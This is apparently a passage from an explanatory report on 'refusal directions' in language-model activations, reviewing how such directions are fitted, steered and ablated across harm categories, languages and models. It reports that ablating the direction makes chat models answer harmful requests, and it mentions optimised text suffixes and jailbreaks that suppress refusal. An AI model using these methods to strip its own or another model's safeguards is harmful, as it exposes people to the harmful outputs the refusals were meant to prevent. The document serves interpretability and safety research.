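# Universality of the refusal direction across harm categories, languages, and base and chat models

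## What a refusal direction is and three ways it can be shared

A refusal direction is a direction in a large language model's internal activations that separates requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. Developers train conversational models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. In many of these models, researchers can tell from the activations whether the model will refuse before it produces the first word of its reply. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of thirteen open models, and they could change whether a model refused by changing its activations along that direction.

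Later papers studied how widely the refusal direction is shared. One question is whether requests for malware and requests for hate speech shift the activations in the same way. Another is whether a direction fitted on English prompts also works on Thai ones. A third is whether the direction already exists in the base model or comes from the training that turns it into an assistant. Several papers use the word "universal", but not always in the same sense.

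### The residual stream and the end of the prompt

Language models work on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. The Bau Lab's course on the subject traces the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer adds to the stream twice. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms what the token's own vector holds. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, later layers can use what an early layer wrote. *Talking Heads*, a paper on communication between layers, describes this in two models, where layers write features into small subspaces of the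 stream for later layers to read.

In Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, the activation vector has 1,536 numbers in the version with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 in the version with 14 billion (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*). A direction in this space is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the vector. The weighted sum of an activation's numbers is a single number that measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

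Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and refuses some of them. An "unsteered" chat model is one running without any intervention.

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. Some of these tokens come after the user's text. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta: a marker that ends the turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a double line break. A "prompt-final position" is the position of any one of these tokens between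 the user's text and the reply.

The template tokens at the end of the prompt are a good place to look. A token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only vectors at the end of the prompt can draw on the whole request. The template tokens are also identical for every prompt, so any difference between two prompts' activations at the word "assistant" must come from the user's text. These tokens affect behaviour too. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) left them out of the prompt in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%.

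### Fitting a direction and scoring a prompt

The usual method is the difference in means. A researcher takes a set $R$ of prompts that the model refuses and a set $N$ of prompts that it answers, runs the model on all of them, and records the residual stream $x(p)$ for each prompt $p$ at one chosen layer and one prompt-final position. The direction is the average over the first set minus the average over the second:

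$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{p \in N} x(p)$$

The sets need not be large. Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts in each. In practice, $R$ is usually a set of harmful prompts and $N$ a set of harmless ones, a substitution that causes problems later in this report.

The vector $r$ has a length as well as a direction, and the length is the distance between the two averages. Dividing by it gives the unit vector $\hat r$. The score of a new prompt is the projection of its activation onto that unit vector:

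$$s(p) = \hat r \cdot x(p)$$

A high score means that the activation lies towards the refused side. Turning scores into predictions requires a threshold, and the natural choice is the midpoint between the average scores of the two sets. The AUROC, the usual measure of how well the scores rank the prompts, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random refused prompt scores higher than a random answered one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

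The formula yields a different vector for every layer and every token position at the end of the prompt, so one must be chosen. Arditi and colleagues chose separately for each model, picking a candidate that strongly changed refusal when they intervened on it but had little effect on harmless prompts. In nine of the thirteen models it came from the last token, and in both Llama 3 models it came from the first token after the user's text. A direction chosen this way has already passed a causal test on prompts much like those used to compute it, but whether it would pass on other prompts remains open.

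### Steering and ablation

A direction can perfectly separate two groups of prompts without affecting what the model does next, because the later layers may not use it. Researchers intervene on the direction to test whether it has an effect.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it runs. If the model starts refusing harmless requests, the direction is sufficient to produce refusal. When Arditi and colleagues steered Gemma 7B, a chat model from Google, it refused to list the physical benefits of yoga. In ablation, researchers remove only the component of the activations along the direction, so that every prompt scores zero on it. If the model now answers harmful requests it used to refuse, its refusals depended on that component.

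The outcome measure is usually a refusal rate or its complement, the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The simplest way to identify refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this counts some refusals as answers and some answers as refusals. Arditi and colleagues show an example in which a Llama 3 model with its refusal direction removed was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explained that the Earth is round. Because that reply contains neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful, they also used a second model to judge whether each reply was safe.

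A direction that passes both tests may not be the only one that controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions in the same model that each control refusal and are perpendicular to one another.

### Three claims under one word

Suppose a researcher fits one direction on group A and another on group B. The groups may be two categories of harm, two languages, or a base model and the chat model trained from it. (Directions from a base model and its chat model can be compared because the chat model starts from the base model's weights. The coordinates of unrelated models have no common meaning.) "The direction is shared" can then mean three different things.

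*Predictive transfer* means that scores read from the model's activations along A's direction predict refusal in group B. Researchers test this with AUROC or accuracy at a threshold.

*Geometric agreement* means that two directions are parallel or nearly so. Cosine similarity measures this, and is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Wang and colleagues claim that refusal directions agree in this way across languages. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, report that the directions for eleven categories of refusal do not, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them.

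*Causal transfer* means that intervening on group A's direction changes behaviour in group B. Wang and colleagues also claim this. When they removed a direction fitted on English prompts, models answered harmful requests in other languages. The "universal" in their title covers both this finding and the geometric one, which they offer as the explanation for the transfer.

The three ways of sharing a refusal direction are distinct, so a high cosine does not establish the other two, nor does a middling cosine rule them out. A small example shows why.

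### An example in two dimensions

Take a model whose residual stream has only two numbers. Harmless prompts centre on (0, 0), harmful prompts of category A on (4, 0), and harmful prompts of category B on (2, 3.46). Around each centre the prompts scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both coordinates. Both harmful centres lie at distance 4 from the harmless one. The difference in means for A is (4, 0) and for B it is (2, 3.46), and the cosine between them is

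$$\frac{4 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 3.46}{4 \cdot 4} = 0.5$$

so the two directions stand 60 degrees apart.

A's direction predicts almost perfectly whether a prompt is harmless or from category B, even though it was computed without any B prompts. The score along A's direction is the first coordinate. Harmless prompts average 0 on it and B's prompts average 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between a random B prompt and a random harmless one therefore averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is about 0.998.

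The threshold for A is the midpoint, 2. Nearly all A prompts lie above it and nearly all harmless prompts lie below it. But B's prompts are centred on 2, so a detector with this threshold misses half of them. The same direction therefore looks useless by this measure of predictive transfer, even though it looks excellent by the other.

A third measure is how much of B's displacement remains after ablating A's direction. Ablation sets the first coordinate to zero, which moves B's centre from (2, 3.46) to (0, 3.46). Its distance from the harmless centre shrinks from 4 to 3.46, so 87% of the displacement remains. At cosine $c$, the share that remains is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Even at a cosine of 0.8, which most readers would call high, 60% remains.

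Whether the surviving 87% still produces a refusal depends on what the later layers respond to, which the geometry doesn't show. Under one invented rule, the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1. Under another, it refuses whenever the activation lies more than 2 away from the harmless centre. Before any intervention, the model behaves practically the same under both rules, refusing A and B and answering harmless prompts. After ablation, its behaviour differs between the two rules.

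| The model refuses when | After removing A's direction | After removing B's direction |
|---|---|---|
| the first coordinate exceeds 1 | answers A, answers B | refuses A, answers B |
| the distance from (0, 0) exceeds 2 | answers A, refuses B | refuses A, answers B |

The cosine between A's and B's directions is only 0.5 under both rules, yet A's direction transfers causally to B in full under the first rule and not at all under the second. Transfer under the first rule also runs only one way, since removing B's direction leaves A's prompts at (3, −1.73), where the model still refuses them. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show this asymmetry. A somewhat similar asymmetry appears between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that a direction from English works on Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model seldom refuses even without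 intervention, while directions fitted on those two languages are too weak or noisy to control refusal reliably in any language.

Steering is less useful than ablation for distinguishing the two rules. Under either rule, adding A's or B's full vector to a harmless prompt produces a refusal. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern in three chat models. Strong enough steering along almost any of their eleven directions made the models refuse nearly everything, while removing one of these directions usually overturned far fewer refusals than removing a single direction fitted on a mixture of all eleven categories. The second rule would produce both results, but so would other mechanisms, and real layers do not follow such a simple rule.

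In the two-dimensional example, removing the first coordinate leaves the second unchanged. In a network, however, later layers compute new activations from the altered ones, so removing one direction can also affect others. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, then ablated each of the two in turn. Each ablation reduced how strongly the other direction appeared in later layers. Perpendicular directions can therefore depend on each other, which is another reason not to infer causal relationships from cosine similarity.

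A cosine also needs something to stand against. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so by that standard 0.5 is very high. It is what results when each direction consists of a common part and a part of its own, equally long and all perpendicular. The common part may have little to do with refusal, though. If both directions use the same harmless prompts, as ten of the eleven in Joad and colleagues' comparison do, then any peculiarity of those prompts enters both vectors and pushes the cosine up. (They had a reason for it: with one harmless set, differences between the directions can come only from the refused prompts.)

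Sampling noise has the opposite effect and lowers the cosine. If the direction has length 4, as in the example, and activations have a scatter of 0.5 in each of 4,096 independent coordinates, then two estimates of the same direction, each averaged over 128 fresh prompts per side, have an expected cosine of only about 0.5. Real activations do not scatter equally and independently in every coordinate, so this figure illustrates the risk but does not estimate its size in real models. The obvious safeguard is to split one category's prompts in two, fit a direction on each half, and use the cosine between the two directions as the ceiling for comparisons between categories. Joad and colleagues fitted directions on independent splits of this kind where they had enough prompts.

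### What the contrast contains

The difference in means includes every way the two sets of prompts differ on average, intended or not. In the sample Arditi and colleagues print, the harmful prompts ask about break-ins, phishing and computer viruses, while the harmless ones ask for the syntax of a sentence, two benefits of going to college and a Memorial Day speech. The model refuses the first set and answers the second, but the sets also differ in harm, topic (crime versus something like schoolwork) and wording, any of which could supply a good part of the vector. Arditi and colleagues concede that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or resist any simple reading. The steered Gemma model refused to talk about yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous, which is what one would expect if the vector carried danger along with refusal. However, this is one reply from one model,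 and a model that has begun to refuse will tend to supply some reason.

Suppose that harm in a request adds a vector $u$ to the activation and that the decision to refuse adds a vector $v$. Subtracting the mean activation for answered harmless prompts from that for refused harmful prompts then gives $u + v$, and adding more prompts of those two kinds cannot separate the vectors. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts that the model did not lean towards refusing, which ensures that the difference includes $v$ but does not remove $u$. Isolating $v$ requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Refused harmful minus answered harmful gives $v$ alone if the two sets otherwise match. They seldom do, because models often answer harmful requests that are worded unusually. Zhao and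 colleagues collected both kinds of mismatched case and concluded that harm and refusal have separate directions, best read at different tokens.

Topic contamination can make refusal directions look either less or more shared than they are. Between harm categories, differences in topic make the directions less similar, even if the model has a single mechanism for refusing. Between languages, the bias probably makes them more similar. Wang and colleagues translated one set of English prompts into thirteen other languages, so the harmful and harmless sets differ in topic in the same way in every language. A representation of topic that the languages share would by itself make the fitted directions more parallel. Interventions are less affected, because removing a component that represents only topic should not stop a model from refusing.

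Wording alone can largely separate harmful prompts from harmless ones within a familiar dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to make this distinction from the activations of seven chat models. The classifiers were about 99% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but only 0 to 43% accurate on two collections of harmful prompts from outside the training datasets. A word-counting classifier with no access to the activations did nearly as well on familiar data, mostly scoring above 95%. The researchers then rewrote harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the grammar, for instance by replacing a bomb with bread. The classifiers recognised only 8 to 37% of these rewrites as harmless.

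These classifiers were support vector machines, which use a different method from the difference in means, and the researchers mostly read the last layer, where the activations are already close to the output words. Their scores are also accuracies at a fixed threshold, the measure that failed first in the two-dimensional example while the ranking held up. The activations may therefore still have carried the distinction when accuracy collapsed on new datasets. The rewrites are harder to explain this way, because accuracy rose back to between 83 and 100% when the researchers paraphrased the same harmless content into a different sentence form. Since only the form had changed, the classifiers were responding to the phrasing.

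## One direction in thirteen chat models, and the finding of several

Arditi and colleagues first looked for the refusal circuit, the particular neurons and attention heads that carry a model from a harmful request to a refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that previewed their paper, describes the attempt. The standard methods gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight, so they asked a coarser question, whether the many kinds of harmful prompt all lead to refusal through one intermediate feature. If that feature is a bottleneck, erasing it should stop the model from refusing, and adding it to a harmless prompt should make the model refuse.

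### The test on thirteen models

They tested both predictions on thirteen chat models from four developers. Four were Qwen models with 1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, and five were Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion. The rest were two Gemma models (2 and 7 billion) and two Yi models from the Chinese company 01.AI (6 and 34 billion).

The researchers pooled harmful prompts from public collections such as AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and took harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. In the post, they chose each model's direction solely by how well removing it stopped refusals on a separate set of harmful prompts. The procedure in the paper also discards candidate directions that fail to cause refusals when added, or whose removal changes the model's answers to harmless prompts too much.

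This change matters for the second prediction because the paper's procedure selects directions partly for their ability to cause refusals. The post's procedure did not favour such directions, so the finding that the selected ones caused refusals was a separate result.

Both predictions held across the thirteen models. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful test prompts and led the models to give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests from Alpaca.

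Wollschläger and colleagues later repeated the removal test on seven chat models, of which only Llama 3 8B was among the original thirteen. They computed the difference in means from a larger pool of 1,184 harmful and 1,184 harmless prompts. The table gives the models' compliance rates on harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which Arditi and colleagues also used for testing, and from SORRY-Bench.

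| Model | JailbreakBench, unsteered | JailbreakBench, direction removed | SORRY-Bench, unsteered | SORRY-Bench, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 78.6% | 10.4% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3% | 79.1% | 7.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 79.7% | 14.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.4% | 53.1% | 9.2% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.4% | 68.5% | 16.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1% | 69.2% | 22.7% | 63.1% |
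| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.9% | 76.2% | 17.9% | 69.6% |

These rates come from a judge model that scores how much harmful help a reply gives. A reply that neither refuses nor helps therefore counts against the intervention, so the gap between 79% and 100% includes such replies as well as refusals.

### What pooled prompts can establish about categories

The 100 JailbreakBench prompts are split evenly across ten categories, including malware, fraud, harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Arditi and colleagues report one result per model for the whole set, with no breakdown by category.

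A high enough average still limits how badly any one category can do. *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, a replication posted on LessWrong, reports that 97 of the 100 prompts succeeded after the direction was removed, though the replication is informal and the figure deserves some caution. Even if all three failures fell in the same category, the intervention worked on seven of that category's ten prompts. An average of 79% is much less informative, because the intervention could have failed on almost every prompt in two categories.

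So one direction can be enough for a broad mixture of harms. Whether a direction fitted on fraud would also control refusals about malware is a separate matter, and the pooled design cannot settle it. If every category uses the same harmless prompts, the pooled difference in means is the average of the categories' own differences $r_k$, weighted by each category's share $w_k$ of the harmful prompts:

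$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Such an average can lean towards every category even when the categories' own directions lie far apart. Suppose there are ten equally common categories whose directions have the same length and a cosine of 0.5 between any two. The cosine between the pooled direction and each of the ten is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.74$$

Removing the pooled direction leaves 67% of each category's displacement from the harmless centre, while removing another category's direction leaves 87%. If the model stops refusing once less than 75% remains, removing the pooled direction stops refusals in all ten categories, but removing one category's direction stops them only in that category. Arditi and colleagues would have seen the same success in such a model, even though no category's direction transfers to another.

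They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a cloud of points varies most, on the activations of harmful and harmless prompts together. In the middle and later layers of Gemma 7B, the first axis alone separated the two sets, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference in means. The post calls this strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. But two compact groups that lie far apart will always vary most along the line between them, so the result shows that the gap between the groups is large compared with the spread within each. Smaller differences would show up on later axes, and the model could still use them when it refuses.

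### Searching for other directions

Computing a difference in means cannot show whether other vectors would have the same effect. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for such vectors by gradient descent, starting from a random vector and adjusting it in small steps while the model stayed fixed. They optimized each vector for three effects: adding it to harmless prompts should produce refusals, removing it should make the model answer harmful prompts, and removing it should leave the answers to harmless prompts unchanged.

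The directions from the search controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means. In each of the seven models, compliance on JailbreakBench after removing one was within 2.3 percentage points of compliance after removing the other. Removing the new directions also did less harm to other performance. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemma 2 2B scores 55.8% unsteered, 47.8% without its difference in means and 51.4% without the direction from the search. Across the models, such losses were 40% smaller on average with the search's directions. The difference in means evidently includes something besides refusal, and the search could leave part of it out.

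The number of usable directions a model seems to have also depends on the method. For Qwen 2.5 7B, only one of the differences in means from all layers and positions met the selection criteria of Arditi and colleagues. A researcher using only this method might well conclude that the model has a single refusal direction.

### Concept cones

A concept cone is a set of directions that all control the same behaviour. To build one with $N$ dimensions, take $N$ unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ that are all perpendicular to one another, and form every mixture in which no vector has a negative weight:

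$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \text{ not all zero}$$

A cone with one edge vector is a single direction. With two it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the region between the floor and two walls in the corner of a room. Mixtures of the edge vectors must also work, so Wollschläger and colleagues optimised the vectors together with random mixtures of them. They then drew 256 directions from each finished cone and measured compliance after removing each one.

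Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models. The weakest directions get weaker as the number of dimensions grows, with no sharp cutoff between cones that work and cones that don't. In Gemma 2 2B they deteriorate markedly at five, so four is the better figure for that model. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the decline starts at fewer dimensions in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for perpendicular directions that control refusal because their activation vectors have more components.

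They also asked whether different directions in a cone help with different prompts. For each harmful prompt, they tried several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one. For comparison, they randomly sampled the same number of replies using one fixed direction. Varying the direction worked better with few tries, which suggests that the directions complement one another. With many tries, chance variation in the replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

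Does a cone mean that a model has several ways of deciding to refuse? It need not, as a very simple model shows. Put harmless prompts at (0, 0) and harmful prompts at (1, 1), and let the model refuse whenever the sum of the two coordinates exceeds 1.5. Removing the first coordinate leaves a sum of 1, so the model answers. Removing the second has the same effect. For any direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first axis, the sum that remains after removal is

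$$1 - \sin 2\theta$$

Between 0 and 90 degrees this never exceeds 1, so removing any direction in that quarter of the plane stops the refusals. Adding enough of any such direction to a harmless prompt causes a refusal. These directions form a two-dimensional concept cone, even though the model's decision depends on a single number. The example also shows why the cone excludes negative weights. Harmful prompts have no component along (1, −1), so removing that direction changes nothing.

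The same model with more coordinates reproduces the decline at higher dimensions. Suppose five coordinates contribute equally and the threshold is three quarters of their usual sum. Removing one coordinate leaves four fifths of the sum, so the model still refuses. Removing the direction midway between all five leaves nothing. The directions at the edges of the cone are therefore the first whose removal no longer stops refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues expected this too, which is one reason they trained on the edge vectors directly.

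### Directions that do not act through one another

As the previous section described, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference in means. That finding is harder to fit into this picture, because in the model that adds up coordinates, the difference in means points along the diagonal, and removing a direction perpendicular to it has no effect.

The perpendicular direction can control refusal even though scores along it do little to separate harmful from harmless prompts at the layer and position where the researchers fitted the difference in means. At that point, the two sets must have the same average score along any direction perpendicular to the difference in means. One explanation is that the sets differ along this direction at other layers or tokens, where the ablation also applies. Another is that removing a component common to all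 prompts moves every activation further from refusal.

The second direction could also work indirectly, by weakening the difference in means in later layers. Removing either direction weakened the other, so refusal might still depend on a single direction, with the second acting only through it. To rule this out, Wollschläger and colleagues introduced a stricter condition, *representational independence*.

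Take two directions, $\lambda$ and $\mu$. First run the model on harmful prompts without intervention and record the cosine between the activation and $\lambda$ at every layer. Then run it again with $\mu$ removed throughout and record the same cosines. If $\mu$ influences $\lambda$ anywhere along the way, the two records will differ. Finally, swap the roles of the two directions. They are representationally independent if neither removal changes the other's record at any layer $l$:

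$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda}, \mu)$$

The search penalizes departures from these equalities, so the directions it finds are only nearly independent. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for five such directions in turn, each independent of the difference in means and of all the earlier ones. Removing any of them made models comply more often than removing a random vector did, but the effect was smaller for directions found later.

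Each of these directions is fairly weak on its own. In one experiment, the researchers searched for strings of text that suppress the first of the independent directions when appended to a harmful prompt. The strings got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. This shows that input text can move the direction, so it is not merely a quirk of artificial activations. But both rates are well below every rate in the table for removing the difference in means.

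In Gemma 2 2B, compliance rose with each additional independent direction removed, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers did not produce this gain. The LessWrong replication is consistent with this. It tested two variants that used directions from the individual layers, one of which left out the layer normally selected. They succeeded on 97 and 98 of 100 prompts, compared with 97 for the usual method. The differences in means from different layers therefore look like versions of the same direction.

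Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their evidence is good for several separate contributions to refusal, but weaker for several separate decisions. They count directions as independent if the directions don't alter one another. The two coordinates in the simple model above roughly meet that condition, because removing one leaves the other unchanged, yet both are added into the same sum. Removing more of them lowers the sum further, just as removing more independent directions raised compliance in Gemma. The researchers also left the last tenth of the layers out of the independence condition, because imposing it so close to the output would constrain the model's words too much. The contributions could combine in those layers.

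The paper acknowledges a second limitation of its search. Every direction was optimised towards the same target replies, which the model generated under interventions on its difference-in-means direction. More varied targets might reveal mechanisms that this search missed. The paper also didn't test whether each direction serves a particular kind of harm, so its results don't show that the five independent directions correspond to separate categories such as fraud or malware.

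### Why so few dimensions are enough

Even a five-dimensional cone is tiny in a space of thousands of dimensions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests that refusal occupies so few dimensions because models learn to refuse from examples that nearly all begin the same way.

During training, the model compares its predicted first word with the first word of the example refusal and adjusts itself to reduce the error. At the last layer, the gradient of that error for prompt $i$ is

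$$g_i = W p_i - w_{r_i}$$

Here $p_i$ holds the probabilities the model assigns to each first token, $W$ holds the output vectors of all tokens, and $w_{r_i}$ is the output vector of the refusal's first token. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", $w_{r_i}$ is the same for a question about bombs and a question about fraud. Training then tends to push the activations for both in a shared direction, unless the other term cancels the effect.

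Labunets measures how concentrated these pushes are by their stable rank, which is the total squared size of a set of vectors divided by the part along their strongest single direction. It equals 1 when all the vectors are parallel. For the first-token targets alone, it is one divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. The stable rank is therefore 1 if all refusals begin with the same token, 1.25 if 80% do, and 4 if refusals are split equally among four opening tokens.

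The experiments used OLMo 2 1B Instruct, an open model with public training checkpoints. Refusal examples changed the model's activations in ways that partly matched the directions along which its refusals lie. When Labunets fine-tuned the model on refusals with more varied openings, the stable rank went up and removing a single difference in means had less effect. The result may not hold for the larger models in the other experiments, because it comes from one model with a billion parameters and relies partly on synthetic fine-tuning data. If it does hold, refusal has few dimensions partly because developers taught models to refuse in a narrow set of phrases. Categories of harm could then share a direction because refusals in those categories open with the same words, regardless of how the model represents the harms themselves.

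### Sufficient, unique and universal

A direction is sufficient for a group of prompts if intervening on it controls whether the model refuses them, and unique if no other direction does so. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is sufficient for a mixture of harms, to the degree that refusal rates fell. Wollschläger and colleagues found that the direction is not unique in any of the seven models they tested, including Llama 3 8B, for which Arditi and colleagues had reported a single direction.

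For a refusal direction to be universal, the same direction must be sufficient in every group. It isn't enough for each category or language to have some direction that works, because those directions might all differ. But the direction doesn't have to be unique. A model with a five-dimensional cone could still have one direction inside it that controls refusal for every category in every language.

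Because more than one direction can control refusal, finding clearly different directions for two groups of prompts does not prove that no single direction controls refusal in both. In a cone, even two perpendicular directions can control refusal of the same prompts. The moderate cosines that Joad and colleagues found between types of refusal therefore leave open whether one direction could control them all, which only a test of causal transfer can settle.

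Some later work compares whole cones instead of single vectors. *RefusalGuard* (2026) presents a method for preserving refusals when developers fine-tune a chat model. It uses the original model's cone as a fixed reference and tracks how the activations of harmful prompts move relative to it during fine-tuning, which can reveal that they have drifted away from the cone. Where necessary, it also fits a new cone to the fine-tuned model and compares it with the original to detect whether the region that controls refusal has itself moved.

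## Judging a request harmful and deciding to refuse it

Most of the directions described so far can capture both the model's judgment that a request is harmful and its decision to refuse. This matters for universality because a model could represent fraud and hate speech differently and still refuse both through one direction. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harm from refusal in three chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply.

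### Sorting the mismatched prompts

Refusal seems to depend on the template between these two tokens. Leaving out the template tokens after the instruction lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2, in addition to the large drop in Llama 3 described earlier. Zhao and colleagues therefore guessed that the models represent harm by the end of the instruction but form the refusal only while processing the template.

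To test this, they computed two averages at each layer and each of the two tokens: the mean activation for refused harmful prompts and the mean for answered harmless prompts. These centres differ in both harm and refusal, so the test depends on mismatched prompts. A harmful request that the model answers resembles one centre in its harm and the other in its outcome, so the centre it lies closer to indicates what the token mainly represents. For an activation $h$, the score is

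$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

A positive score puts the activation on the refused harmful side.

The researchers added SORRY-Bench to their other collections to find enough harmful requests that the models answer. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent prompts with alarming words. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options" to make money.

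At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered still fell on the harmful side, and harmless requests that it refused still fell on the harmless side. At the last template token, both groups switched sides. The switch appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also checked the neighbouring tokens, but only the last instruction token sorted both groups by harm in all three models.

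The result at the template token is better supported than the one at the last instruction token. The harmless centre includes XSTest prompts that the models answered, so the refused XSTest prompts might lie close to it at the last instruction token because they share its wording. But wording can't explain why the same prompts move to the refused side a few tokens later. The last instruction token also varies from prompt to prompt, unlike the template tokens. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, which token came last in the instruction explained how prompts scored along a harm direction measured at that token. If the harmful prompts are mostly commands, a question mark at the end of a prompt could therefore be mistaken for a sign of harmlessness.

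### Two directions from the same contrast

Zhao and colleagues next computed a direction at each of the two tokens, using the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts. They called one the harmfulness direction and the other the refusal direction based on the token where they read the activations, so the names depend on the clustering result.

Ordinary steering does little to distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts produced refusals 94% of the time at the best layer, and adding the refusal direction did so 100% of the time. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. These results are consistent with harm being an input to the decision to refuse, but also with the harmfulness direction being a weaker version of the refusal direction.

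The cosine between the harm and refusal directions is low, averaging about 0.1 in Llama 2, but it varies a lot with depth. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) refitted both directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In Llama 3.1, the cosine peaked around layer 12 and then fell, and the directions were nearly perpendicular at layer 27. They report that the structure recurs in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a cleaner separation in a multilingual model, where at every layer the harm direction was almost perpendicular to the change that accompanies refusal.

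Steering Llama 3 worked best at layers 9 and 11, close to the depth where Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions most alike in Llama 3.1. A refusal direction selected for its effect on behaviour may therefore still encode a good deal of information about harmfulness, even when researchers extract it at the template tokens.

### A question that reverses the answer

Judging a request harmful and being inclined to refuse it normally both lead to a refusal, so Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which they lead to different answers. The prompt describes what a user wants and then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Steering that makes a harmless request seem harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should leave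 the answer as "No".

Qwen2 gave these results:

| Request | Intervention | Expected answer without steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | add the harmfulness direction | No | moves towards Certainly |
| Harmless | add the refusal direction | No | mostly stays No |
| Harmless | subtract the refusal direction | No | tends towards Certainly |
| Harmful | subtract the harmfulness direction | Certainly | moves towards No |
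| Harmful | subtract the refusal direction | Certainly | mostly stays Certainly |

The second row is weak evidence because the model was already going to answer "No". In the third, subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request moved the model towards "Certainly". If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made "No" even more likely. The direction seems to control whether the reply opens negatively or positively. Llama 3 behaved similarly, and so did Qwen2 with differently worded questions.

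Changing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to a question about harm, while changing them along the refusal direction had a different effect. This is stronger evidence than the clusters because it concerns how the model uses the information.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, though, because the interventions differ in location as well as direction. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template, because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. That fits their account of where refusal forms. They also adapted the question to each model, since these fairly small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

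Other cases point to the same separation. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) lowered the refusal score at the template but left the harmfulness score at the instruction high. Persuasive rewrites sometimes lowered the harmfulness score too. When the researchers fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the models began answering new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed.

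### A control that failed on Llama

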